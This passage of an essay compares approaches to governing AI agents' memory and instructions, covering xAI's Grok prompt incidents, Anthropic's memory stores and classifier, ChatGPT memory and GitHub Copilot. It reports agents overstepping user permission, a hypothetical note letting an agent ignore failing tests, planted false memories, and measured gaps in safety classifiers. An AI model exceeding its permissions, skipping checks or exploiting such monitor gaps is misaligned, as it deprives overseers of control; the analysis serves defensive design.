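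| A new rule on political topics, in a vendor's system prompt | All users' | Public answers that nobody can take back | Approve, with two reviewers |

Software has to assign the tier before anyone reviews the change. AWS advises against leaving this to a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the agent, because the content could lead the model to mark a risky request as harmless. A program that follows fixed rules should make the final decision. This works well for the view that only shared instructions need approval, because a program can easily check a file's location.

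Sorting changes by location alone would put some in the wrong tier. If a triage agent stores a false allergy record, $n$ in the formula is small because the record affects one patient, but $c$ is enormous because the error could kill that patient. The program therefore also needs rules about content, such as holding every change to a medical record for review.

The two AWS documents differ on the lowest tier. One lets low-risk, reversible actions proceed, while the other suggests a baseline in which the system can read without approval but needs one reviewer even for a low-risk write. Under that baseline the spelling preference would wait for approval, which is close to the view that a person should approve everything. For routine cases, AWS proposes standing approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a narrow pattern once and matching requests then go through. It says companies should be able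 to revoke these approvals and should never grant one for a whole type of operation without limits.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok shows what can go wrong when a gate exists but doesn't cover every route. In May 2025, Grok's account on the social network X answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. A person made this edit; the model did not rewrite its own instructions.

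xAI already reviewed prompt changes, but the person had circumvented the process. It had blamed an employee's unapproved edit in February too, after Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Company policy required review, but the software evidently let people change the live prompt without it.

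xAI promised three measures in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

In July the bot failed more seriously, posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had changed the published prompt just beforehand so that Grok would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Software developer Simon Willison guessed that this change caused the failure.

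xAI later blamed different text. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said that an update to code upstream of the bot had brought in a set of outdated instructions late on July 7. Its engineers ran experiments to find which lines mattered. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others called for replies that matched the tone of the post. As a result, the bot echoed extremist posts in the same thread. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

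Willison found that the line about offending people was missing from xAI's published prompt history. xAI published its prompts manually, so the public record could differ from what the model received, and outside readers had been examining the wrong text. He recommended software that publishes each prompt when it goes into use.

Requiring approval for changes to the prompt file would not have covered the code that added the old instructions. To cover that code, a company has to compare the complete text the software assembles with the text the reviewer approved. Even that comparison would miss material that changes with each question, such as search results. A few days later, xAI reported that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and adopted the name. A model's training also affects how it responds to a prompt. Willison quoted the programmer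 Ian Bicking, who argued that a small prompt change couldn't push other companies' models into Nazism.

xAI's record on the three promised measures has been mixed since then. It kept publishing its prompts for a while. In mid-July it posted its prompt changes for the surname problem on GitHub, and in October 2025 its page there still listed the prompt collection as public, though the prompts may not have been current. In April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the system prompts of its chat products, which suggests that xAI had stopped or that he didn't count its collection.

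The July failure was an early test of the monitoring team. xAI said it noticed bad responses on the morning of July 8, but the update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time that day. If the team was already working, it didn't stop the bot quickly. The failure is a weaker test of the extra checks on employees, because the instructions came through a code update.

### Many small notes against one reviewed rule

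The main objection to this view is that private notes also reach the model, by another route. A team may spend an hour agreeing on one rule while each member's agent collects dozens of notes that nobody checks. In the deployment that Aggarwal and Ghalaty describe, the shared instructions came to 3,181 words and one developer's personal rules to 1,628, so about a third of the text was outside the shared file. Claude Code gives neither set priority, so the model may follow a personal rule when it conflicts with a shared one.

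Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested how stored preferences affect an agent's tool calls. They wrote 105 scenarios in seven professional fields, in which the memory held traits irrelevant to the task, such as impatience or cost-consciousness. For example, a note that a user looks for cheap flights might lead an agent to order too little backup storage for a client. The agents' settings got worse at rates of 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with the irrelevant preferences. All eight models showed the effect.

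The researchers repeatedly refined the scenarios to stress the models, so everyday rates are probably lower. Their more important finding for the objection is that the preferences shifted the models' internal activity in the same direction as explicit instructions did. A note that its author regards as a fact about a person can therefore work like a rule. Warnings in the prompt and filters for irrelevant memories did not fully solve the problem.

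The number of notes may matter as well as their content. Du describes how a model focuses less on any single item as more memory enters its context window, so a reviewed rule may lose influence even if no note contradicts it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for behaviour that moves away from the original instructions as biases build up in memory. Neither work measures how many private notes it takes to outweigh a shared rule.

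Supporters can reply that approving every note wouldn't solve this either. "The user is careful with money" is true and harmless, and a reviewer who saw it alone would accept it, then accept the next ten like it. The problem comes from how the notes add up and from the tasks where the agent applies them. Teams can instead put firm limits in settings that software enforces, where no number of notes can change them. They can cap how much each session loads, as Claude Code does by loading only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes index. They can also review the output, since a colleague who checks the agent's code may catch the effect of a note they have never seen.

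This reply works for preferences and plain facts. It is weaker for a private note such as "API tests are broken, ignore failures", which changes how carefully the agent works on a product that other people use. The better rule is to require approval for any note that lets an agent skip a check, spend money or delete something, wherever the note is kept. For other notes, someone has to read the whole collection from time to time. Claude Code has an audit command that looks for contradictions and outdated references in instruction files, but by default it doesn't cover the auto memory notes, so users have to inspect those themselves.

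## The view that people should inspect and undo changes afterwards

Supporters of retrospective review would let changes take effect at once and have people read and correct them afterwards. Most changes to memory are small, such as the name of a test server or a preference for British spelling, and anyone who finds a wrong one can usually restore the old text within a minute. Requiring approval beforehand delays every change in order to stop a few, and while the agent's notes await approval, it keeps making mistakes that they would have prevented.

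Asking people to approve changes first could also interrupt them often. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT histories that 80 users had requested from OpenAI and donated. In the conversations that led to at least one saved memory, ChatGPT updated its memory after about one message in eleven, 2,050 times in all.

Reviewers also know more about a change once agents have used it. The note "Start Redis before running the API tests" looks harmless when an agent drafts it. After agents have used it for a week, the reviewer may see that it led them to start a second copy on a shared server where Redis was already running. If the system logs what agents read, the reviewer can also skip the notes that no agent has opened.

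Some companies that let agents learn this way report large gains. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the Japanese e-commerce company Rakuten credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency. Rakuten also says that learning "stays under our control" because it can observe the memory and confine it to one workspace. It doesn't explain how it measured the errors or say how the same agents would have performed if a person had approved each note.

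The argument assumes that people can see every change, find out where it came from and restore the old text. Anthropic gives developers most of what they need for this, while OpenAI gives ChatGPT users much less.

### Memory stores in Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for developers who build and run agents. A developer can attach up to eight memory stores to a session, each read-only or read-write. The file system blocks writes to read-only stores. A company might keep its standards in a read-only store and give each user a separate read-write store for notes.

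Access is set separately for each session and defaults to read-write. If a developer forgets to change the setting for one session, the agent in that session can rewrite the standards that every other agent reads. A team that relies on read-only access therefore has to check the setting everywhere its software creates sessions.

Every change to a memory adds a version to the store's history. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* specifies that each version records the time, the kind of change (created, modified or deleted), the text, and who or what made the change. This can be a person, an API key, a service account (an identity for a program) or a session. When an agent makes the change, the record identifies the session but not the person who started it, so a reviewer has to look up the session to learn more.

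Suppose an agent adds "API tests are broken, ignore failures" to a file of testing notes. A developer who notices the ignored failures lists the file's versions, finds the one that introduced the line, and opens the session named in that version's record. The transcript shows that Redis wasn't running. The service has no restore command, so the developer retrieves the previous version and writes its text back into the file. This creates a new version, so the history keeps both the bad line and its removal.

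Restoring an old version replaces the whole file. If another agent has since added a correct port number, the rollback erases it. In that case the developer should delete only the bad line from the current text.

The port number could also be added while the developer is working. To guard against this, Anthropic supplies a hash, or fingerprint, of each memory's text. The developer's program can send the hash back with its update, and the service applies the update only if the stored text still matches. If another writer has changed the text, the program has to read it again and retry. The check is optional, and it can't help a developer who overwrites a line that was already in the file when they read it. Anthropic advertises that several agents can work on one store without overwriting each other's changes, but its instructions describe the hash check only for updates through the API, not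 for the file edits that agents ordinarily make.

Sometimes a developer needs to erase the old text itself, for instance when an agent has stored a password. Redaction erases the content of an old version but keeps the record of who made the change and when. The developer can't redact the current version, so they first have to write a clean one or delete the memory.

Anthropic keeps each version in the history for only 30 days, although it keeps the recent versions of a live memory for longer. A team that reviews its stores quarterly may therefore find that an agent deleted a useful note two months ago and that the text is gone. The team could reduce this risk by reviewing at least monthly or exporting the versions regularly.

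### How a dream rebuilds a store

Over many sessions, small changes like these leave duplicates and contradictions in a memory store. Anthropic's "dreams" feature cleans them up. The developer chooses the store, the past sessions and the model to use. The service first copies the store, and Claude reorganises only the copy. Claude also adds patterns it finds across the sessions.

The developer can watch Claude work and read the transcript afterwards. If the job fails or the developer cancels it, the partly finished copy remains for inspection. If the job succeeds, the developer can attach the new store to future sessions.

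A developer can steer a dream with written instructions, such as a topic to focus on or content to preserve. Anthropic warns that instructions to edit specific lines, such as "change sentence X to Y", generally have no effect. A reviewer who finds one wrong sentence in the result should edit it directly instead of running the dream again.

Used this way, a dream requires approval, because agents don't read the new memory store until someone attaches it. But Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says developers can either let memory update automatically or review changes "before they land". It also reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests at Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, once its agents used dreaming. It doesn't mention whether anyone at Harvey reviewed the memory changes before the agents used them.

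With automatic updates, a team can still undo an update by attaching the original store to new sessions, if that store is still usable. Anthropic suggests switching to the new store and then archiving or deleting the old one. Archiving is permanent, and developers can't attach an archived store to a new session, so they would first have to copy its contents into another store. Deletion removes the memories and all their versions. It seems wiser to keep the original unchanged until agents have worked with its replacement for a while.

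### Why a rebuilt store is hard to review

A list of edits shows the old text beside the new for each item, so a reviewer can judge each one separately. A dream may move, merge and reword many entries at once, so an ordinary diff can show whole files disappearing and others appearing. The reviewer has to work out where each old entry went in a store that can hold 10,000 memories, whether merged entries kept the conditions of the originals, and whether the transcripts, as many as 100 of them, support each new "insight".

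Suppose one note reads "Start Redis before running the API tests", and another is a warning that Redis is always running on the shared server and nobody should start a second copy. Claude might merge them into "Always start Redis before the API tests". Someone reading only the new store would find nothing wrong with that line.

Rewriting can also lose far more than one condition. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that rewrote its entire collection of lessons after each step of a test involving everyday apps. At step 60 the collection had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One rewrite later it had 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% achieved with no lessons at all. This is a single case from an older memory method, and it doesn't show that Anthropic's dreams fail in this way. A reviewer would also notice that a store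 had lost 99% of its text, but could much more easily miss the loss of one exception in a store of normal size.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative keeps the lessons as numbered items, each with counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. A model drafts a few new or corrected items, and an ordinary program merges them into the collection, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. On their agent tests, this method scored 10.6% higher on average than those they compared it with. They didn't study human reviewers, but short lists of numbered changes should be much easier for a person to check. The method also removes items that look like duplicates, and a reviewer would need to see those removals too.

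Teams that use dreams can reduce the amount of review. They can list the notes that must survive, tell Claude to keep them unchanged, and have a simple program confirm that the new store contains their exact wording. The program can also list old files that have no counterpart in the new store. A person still has to read the merged and newly added entries, but no longer has to check the listed notes or search for missing files.

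The rebuild also makes it harder to trace where an entry came from. Each store has its own version history, so the record of which session first wrote a note stays in the old store. The new store's record for a rewritten note will probably list the session in which the dream ran. A reviewer can read that session's transcript, but may also need the old store to trace the note further.

### Notes written to the old store in the meantime

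Agents can keep writing to the original store while a dream runs and someone reviews the result. Anthropic describes no step that adds these later notes to the result.

Suppose a dream starts at ten in the morning. At eleven, an agent saves a test server's new port number in the original store, and a developer deletes a false note from it. The dream finishes at noon, someone reviews the result, and the team adopts it at five. Agents now have the old port number, and the false note may be back too. The longer the review takes, the more the two stores can differ.

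One remedy is to list every version added to the original store since the dream began and apply those changes to the new store before adopting it. Another is to make the original read-only for new sessions during the dream and the review, and give agents a small extra store for new notes, which the team can keep attached after the switch.

Developers can attach stores only when they create a session, so sessions already running will keep using the old store after the switch. The team should wait for these sessions to end, or check the old store once more when they do.

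### How ChatGPT moved away from a list

OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. Users could open the list, read each entry and delete any they didn't want.

Users hadn't asked for most of those entries. Dash and colleagues found an explicit request behind only 84 of the 2,050 changes, or 4%. They searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests in other wording, but the share is too low for that to matter much. Most of the entries, 84%, were directly based on what the user had told ChatGPT. By GPT-4o's classification, 35% of the participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't save such sensitive details unless asked. That figure is approximate, because the model agreed with human annotators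 only 74% of the time on personal data. The old system already changed memory first and let people inspect it later, with the advantage that a user could find the health entry and delete it.

In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that draws on past chats as well as the list. OpenAI considered it a supplement that was not good enough to work alone. The system it launched on June 4, 2026, first to paying users in the United States, is meant to be the main memory. After a trip, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" without anyone asking. Instead of a list, users get a written profile called a memory summary, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes as sorted into topics such as work, hobbies and travel.

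### What ChatGPT users can see and change

Users can read the summary, ask ChatGPT what it remembers, and open Sources, which may appear under an answer and list the chats, files, emails or saved memories that contributed to it. They can type a correction into the summary or highlight the words they want to change. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains the other controls, several of which remove less than users might expect from their names.

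| What the user does | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less often | The chat or file it came from |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that entry | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | The chat is gone | Any saved memory that ChatGPT made from it |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
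| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information in the summary goes, and memory stops | Past chats, from which ChatGPT may learn again if the user turns memory back on |

To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete it from memory and from every chat, file and connected app that contains it. Otherwise ChatGPT may pick it up again.

A bigger problem for retrospective review is that users can't see everything. OpenAI says the summary is a high-level view that may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The Sources feature also "may not show every factor that shaped a response". Suppose ChatGPT keeps recommending cheap hotels, and the user finds nothing about money in either place. The user can't tell whether ChatGPT has wrongly inferred that they are short of money or has just given poor advice.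 They can tell it to stop, but they can't check what else any such conclusion affects.

Wrong conclusions of this kind are the hardest errors to find. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that people easily spot a false version of something they said, but may never notice a wrong assumption about them. Such material was common in Dash and colleagues' sample of the older list, where 52% of entries contained psychological information and one recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions. A developer using Claude Managed Agents can list every file in a memory store and read each one in full. ChatGPT users have no equivalent for the new memory, so they can correct what they find but can't confirm they have found everything.

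### The dispute over the explicit list

Some users had relied on the list for more than personal facts. Deltarune's thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, drew several detailed complaints. One user had stored rules for how ChatGPT should revise drafts, handle uncertainty and carry work from one chat to another. With separate entries, this user could find an outdated rule and fix it. Another compared saved memories to a database and the summary to a dashboard, and worried that detailed notes on medication would shrink to "the user has insomnia and uses sleep medication". The users asked for exports, a version history and a way to pin entries so that ChatGPT couldn't rewrite them.

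OpenAI made the change because the old entries went out of date and sometimes contradicted one another. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* also quotes the company as saying that the old system relied on users to manage updates by hand. Few of OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users will maintain such a list for years. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that the company's internal tests also showed better recall and fewer outdated answers.

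The two sides are mostly concerned with different kinds of text. It is useful for a background process to update the date of a trip, but there is no reason for it to reword a rule that the user wrote carefully and still wants. These users kept instructions whose exact wording mattered in a memory store, and the new system summarised them like ordinary notes. A few forum posts can't show how many people did this. Still, the request for pinned entries seems reasonable, since pinning would protect such rules while letting ChatGPT update everything else.

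An OpenAI representative replied in the thread that the summary wasn't intended to replace saved memories, and passed the complaints on. The representative didn't answer one user's question about whether the label "legacy" meant that OpenAI would eventually remove the list. For now, users who have the option can return to the list by choosing "Saved memories" in the memory settings. On some plans the list also has a version history. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the limit for custom instructions, which users write themselves, rose from 1,500 to 5,000 characters on paid plans in July 2026. This helps because exact rules are safer there than in a summary that ChatGPT rewrites.

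OpenAI is more cautious with some organisations. In ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise accounts with a regulated workspace, the new memory is off by default, and an administrator has to make it available. OpenAI's agreement with these customers on protected health information doesn't cover the feature, so staff who use it shouldn't enter such information, even if they limit memory to a single project.

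### Changes since October 2026

OpenAI's basic arrangement has stayed the same. In October it introduced locked chats, which a user opens with a PIN or the device's authentication. New messages in a locked chat don't affect answers elsewhere, but ChatGPT keeps whatever it remembered before the user locked the chat. On November 30, Exame's *ChatGPT, Gemini e Claude agora lembram de você* (2026) still described a summary that users can correct, and still advised them to delete the underlying chats and other sources to remove something.

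Google made Gemini's memory easier to review in November by adding a memory summary. India TV's *Google Gemini gets new Memory Summary tool* reported that the official release was in English, for adult subscribers in the United States. Users can correct the summary by telling Gemini what is wrong. They can also open a history that shows when Gemini added or modified a detail, so someone who checks monthly can focus on recent changes. OpenAI lists a version history only among the controls for saved memories.

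The first results suggest that people will find things to correct. In TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary*, a journalist found a detailed and mostly accurate profile, but it mixed up some of their real interests with subjects they had only used to test Gemini.

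## The view that automated checks should decide and people handle exceptions

If a user reads a memory summary once a month, a wrong entry can stay in use for weeks. Supporters of automated checks want software to examine every change and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. People would also write the rules the software applies.

Supporters of this view argue mainly that confirming a claim is often far easier than discovering it. An agent may have to read hundreds of files to work out that a project keeps its version number in three of them. Once the agent has recorded which three, a model can confirm the claim by opening those files. This takes seconds, so the check can cover every change, including private notes that don't justify a minute of a developer's time.

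A memory can go out of date after a person approves it. Software can repeat a check every time an agent is about to use the memory, which is too often for any company to ask a person.

In the formula for prior approval, an automated check makes the time cost $t$ tiny. But the formula left out the cost of rejecting good changes. Let $r$ be the share of good changes that the check wrongly rejects, and $v$ the value of a good change. The check is then worthwhile when

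$$p\,d\,n\,c > t + (1-p)\,r\,v$$

Human reviewers also reject some good changes, but they can ask a question or correct a note that is nearly right. A check that can only accept or reject would discard the whole note over a small error. When most proposed changes are good, even a small $r$ can do more harm than the bad changes would have.

### How GitHub Copilot checks a memory

GitHub Copilot stores facts about a project without asking a person to approve their content, and checks each fact before using it. In an example from GitHub's engineers, Copilot reviews a pull request in which an experienced developer changes the same version number in three files. It concludes that the three numbers have to match and stores that as a memory.

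| Part | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Subject | API version synchronisation |
| Fact | The client kit, the server and the documentation must give the same API version |
| Citations | Three file names, each with a line number |
| Reason | Mismatched versions can break integrations or cause subtle bugs |

When an agent starts a new session on that project, software adds the most recent memories to its prompt, along with an instruction to open the cited lines before relying on a memory. The agent reads those lines in the current branch, which may differ from the one where Copilot learned the fact. If the lines support the memory, the agent can use it and store it again with a new date. If they contradict it or no longer exist, the agent is encouraged to store a corrected version. This lets Copilot warn a newer developer who updates only one of the three files.

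Old entries also expire. GitHub (2026) announced the feature in January with a 28-day limit on every memory, and repeated that limit in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). GitHub's current documentation specifies more precisely that an entry is deleted after 28 days without use, and that the timer may restart whenever Copilot validates and uses the entry. This suits facts that agents need every week, but a note about a yearly release would disappear long before the next one.

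GitHub considered a background service that would merge duplicate memories and resolve conflicts between them, much as Anthropic's dreams do. Its engineers decided that the service would be complex and expensive at GitHub's scale, and that agents would still have to check memories against the code when reading them.

People keep some control over the project facts Copilot stores. Copilot stores them only when someone with permission to change the code has started the work. Project owners can read and delete the facts, and since May 2026 administrators have been able to turn the feature off for a single project. GitHub says this stops Copilot from storing or reading facts but does not delete existing ones, so Copilot could use them again if someone turns the feature back on.

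### What a citation can't confirm

GitHub's March announcement claimed that Copilot never uses outdated or inaccurate context, but the check can't guarantee that. Three matching version numbers show that the files agree today, not that they have to agree. If a developer copied a poor logging pattern into three files, the citations would support a memory recommending that pattern.

The claim "API tests are broken, ignore failures" would be even harder to check. An agent could cite the test file, but that would prove only that the tests exist. To check the claim properly, the agent would have to start Redis and run the tests.

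The check also depends on the agent following the prompt. GitHub's documentation states that Copilot uses only validated facts, but the engineers don't describe a separate program that withholds facts whose citations fail.

Personal preferences can't be checked against code. GitHub extended the feature to preferences such as a user's communication style and favourite tools (*Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise*, 2026). Copilot may cite a quotation from the user as support, and it uses its "best judgment" to decide whether the preference still applies. Copilot's code review ignores these preferences, which seems sensible because one developer's taste shouldn't affect how Copilot judges a colleague's work.

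### What GitHub's tests measured

GitHub's engineers worried most about outdated, wrong or deliberately planted memories. They added false memories to test projects, with citations to code that was irrelevant or didn't exist. In every case, the agents noticed the contradiction and corrected the memory. The engineers don't say how many cases they tried. These memories also contradicted the code, so reading it should have revealed the errors. The trial didn't cover memories that matched the cited code but contained a wrong conclusion about it.

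They also let agents build up memories from older tasks, with an unusually large share from branches developers had abandoned. With these memories, Copilot's code review improved by 3% in precision (the share of its comments that were right) and 4% in recall (the share of real problems it found).

In an A/B test, GitHub gave memory to only some developers' agents. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Feedback on code review comments was 77% positive with memory and 75% without. Both differences had p-values below 0.00001, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

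This is good evidence that Copilot's memory helps in everyday work. It is weaker evidence for the check, because GitHub compared checked memories with no memories. Unchecked memories or memories approved by a person might have produced most of the same gain. Snowflake's test of approved lessons had the same limitation.

### Checking a memory of a conversation

Automated checks do much worse on conversations than on code. A claim about code can usually be checked against a specific place in the code, while claims about conversations are harder to verify this way.

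*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested a check that asks a model to rate five times, from 0 to 1, how strongly a source supports a proposed memory. The software stores the memory if the average reaches 0.7, and the process takes about a third of a second. Half of the proposed facts in the tests were false. On short, clear texts, the check kept every true fact, and only 1.2% of what it stored was false. On two collections of real conversations, 34% and 37% of the stored facts were false, even though the researchers had already put the correct versions into memory for comparison. The check also rejected 42% of the true facts in one collection and 7% in the other.

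Those rejections matter more when false facts are rare. In the earlier example, three of the 100 proposed changes were bad. At the rates in the first collection, the check would stop two of the three bad changes and reject about 41 good ones. At the rates in the second, it would stop one or two bad changes and reject about seven good ones.

Liu and Zhao's *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) used an auditing method called DERIVAUDIT to examine 400 memories that models had written about long conversations. Each memory cited the passages it drew on, but those passages alone did not support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51% in the other. When the researchers also included up to 12 earlier passages found by search, the combined text supported about 60% of the memories that the cited passages had not. A check that reads only the cited passages would therefore reject many memories that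 the wider conversation supports.

About a fifth of all the memories still lacked support after the search, though some may have had support in passages the search missed. Two separate model assessments supplied most of the labels, and human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample.

Liu and Zhao next asked three openly available models to decide which memories to store. For 391 memories with a clear label, they compared a check of the citations, a check of the wider history, and a more detailed check that also looked at how each memory combined its facts.

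| Checking model | Evidence and method | Unsupported memories stored | Valid memories stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Citations | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| | Wider history, detailed check | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Citations | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| | Wider history, detailed check | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Citations | 83.3% | 94.6% |
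| | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| | Wider history, detailed check | 88.5% | 97.4% |

More history helped Gemma and Llama keep valid memories, but it also led both to accept more unsupported ones. The detailed check helped Gemma and did little for Llama. None of the three would be safe as the only check on a store of conversations. All three are mid-sized models. Liu and Zhao didn't test the best commercial models, which are well ahead of these and might do better.

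### Why combined memories are harder to check

Verifying the memory "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence that the user moved, that they had a new job, and that the job caused the move. A checker may find evidence of the first two in different conversations and accept the third without any. Checking a version number in one line of code doesn't involve a connection like this.

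One memory in the study contained this kind of error. According to the history, a woman named Sharon Brown hoped to establish a sports academy. A separate passage described her social network as supportive. The model that wrote the memory combined these facts and turned the hope into a current activity, recording that she was building the academy with her network's support.

Liu and Zhao tested the effect with 70 sets of matched examples. Qwen rejected only 8.6% of the false memories that combined pieces from different parts of the history, and 11.4% with the detailed check. When the researchers replaced the plausible pieces with irrelevant passages of similar length, the models accepted 10% or less of the false memories, down from 65–88%. So the length of the history doesn't fully explain the errors, and the models accepted the combinations largely because each piece looked right.

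Breaking a memory into many small checks can make a model reject valid memories, because each extra check is another chance to wrongly reject a true detail. The researchers asked the models to confirm four extra true details without changing the memories or the evidence. Gemma's acceptance rate for valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, and Llama's fell from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

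Both kinds of mistake hurt later answers. A model failed 84 to 93 percentage points more often with a distorted memory than with the correct one. Leaving out a valid memory that a question depended on raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 points.

A memory that passes a check can still change later. Liu and Zhao followed memories through repeated rewriting. The share that had changed the time of an event rose from 8.4% at first to 69.7% by the fourth round with Gemma, and from 7.0% to 91.1% with Qwen. The settings varied between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole rise. Even so, a team that consolidates memory in the background should recheck the result against the original conversations rather than the previous summary.

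SelfMem makes such comparisons possible by keeping the conversation in a read-only database. The agent can write and reorganise its notes, and can run a review that flags missing support, outdated facts and contradictions, but it can't alter the record. It can leave dates and prices out of its notes and look them up when it needs them to answer a question. In *SelfMem*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 2,000 questions about long conversations, and it scored 41% to 49% higher than the best alternative. They measured the quality of the answers, so the result doesn't show how many false notes the review caught.

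### Errors that never become exceptions

Sending doubtful cases to a person works only if the automated check flags the right ones. A checker could flag notes with middling support scores, which would help with vague or ambiguous ones. But in Liu and Zhao's tests, the models accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported memories. If people reviewed only flagged memories, they would not have seen those.

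People therefore also have to inspect a random sample of accepted changes, and the sample needs to be fairly large. If someone reads 50 accepted memories and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An error rate that high may be fine for notes about file formatting, but not for notes about medicines.

Reviewing random samples also shows people whether they should keep trusting a rule. Memorywire's learned approvals let through kinds of change that a reviewer has always accepted. They would be safer if the reviewer still saw some of those changes.

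### Anthropic's check on an agent's actions

The best-measured automated check in daily use is the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, so the prompts often interrupted them but stopped few actions.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic's engineers tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

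| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but also cleared some actions that the filter had rightly flagged. With only 52 cases, the true share of misses could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but overestimated what the user had permitted. When a user said "clean up the PR", for example, the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the code's shared history. A check on memories could make a similar mistake. If a user said to skip the API tests for one afternoon, the check might accept a permanent note to skip them.

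The engineers also hide the agent's own explanations from the classifier, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Adding the agent's messages and the results of its tools made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Copilot's memories and memorywire's review messages both have a field where the agent can give a reason. It would be worth testing whether a checking model judges memories better without seeing that reason.

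These figures cover only actions. Claude's auto memory notes are exempt from the classifier, so a false note can enter the memory store unexamined. The classifier may later stop a dangerous command that results from the note, but it can't stop the note from leading an agent to ignore a test failure.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell as they saw more prompts, but the classifier's block rate didn't depend on the length of the session. The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code.

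Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier with artificial attacks. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it protects. These attacks were a different, deliberately malicious set, so the result doesn't show that the earlier 17% has dropped to 7%. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation lists a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, as the usual classifier, in place of the Sonnet 4.6 that produced the March figures.

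Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the classifier may not explain all of the difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

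When the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody can answer, the action stays blocked and the agent continues. A similar rule for memory would need a default for unattended agents, and keeping the old text seems safest.

### Accepting instructions that pass a test suite

A check can also test a change by its results. To do this for an instruction file, a team collects tasks with known answers and runs the agent on them with the current file. A model reads the failures and proposes an edit. The agent repeats the tasks with the edited file, and software keeps the edit if the score is higher.

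jedi.be's *Self-Tuning Context* describes an engineer, Mitko Vasilev, who uses such a loop on a 20-year-old codebase. The loop can discover oddities that nobody thought to write down, such as a service that reports success when it has failed. The article also cites results for an optimiser called GEPA, which raised one Claude model's pass rate on coding tasks from 79% to 98% by improving its instructions.

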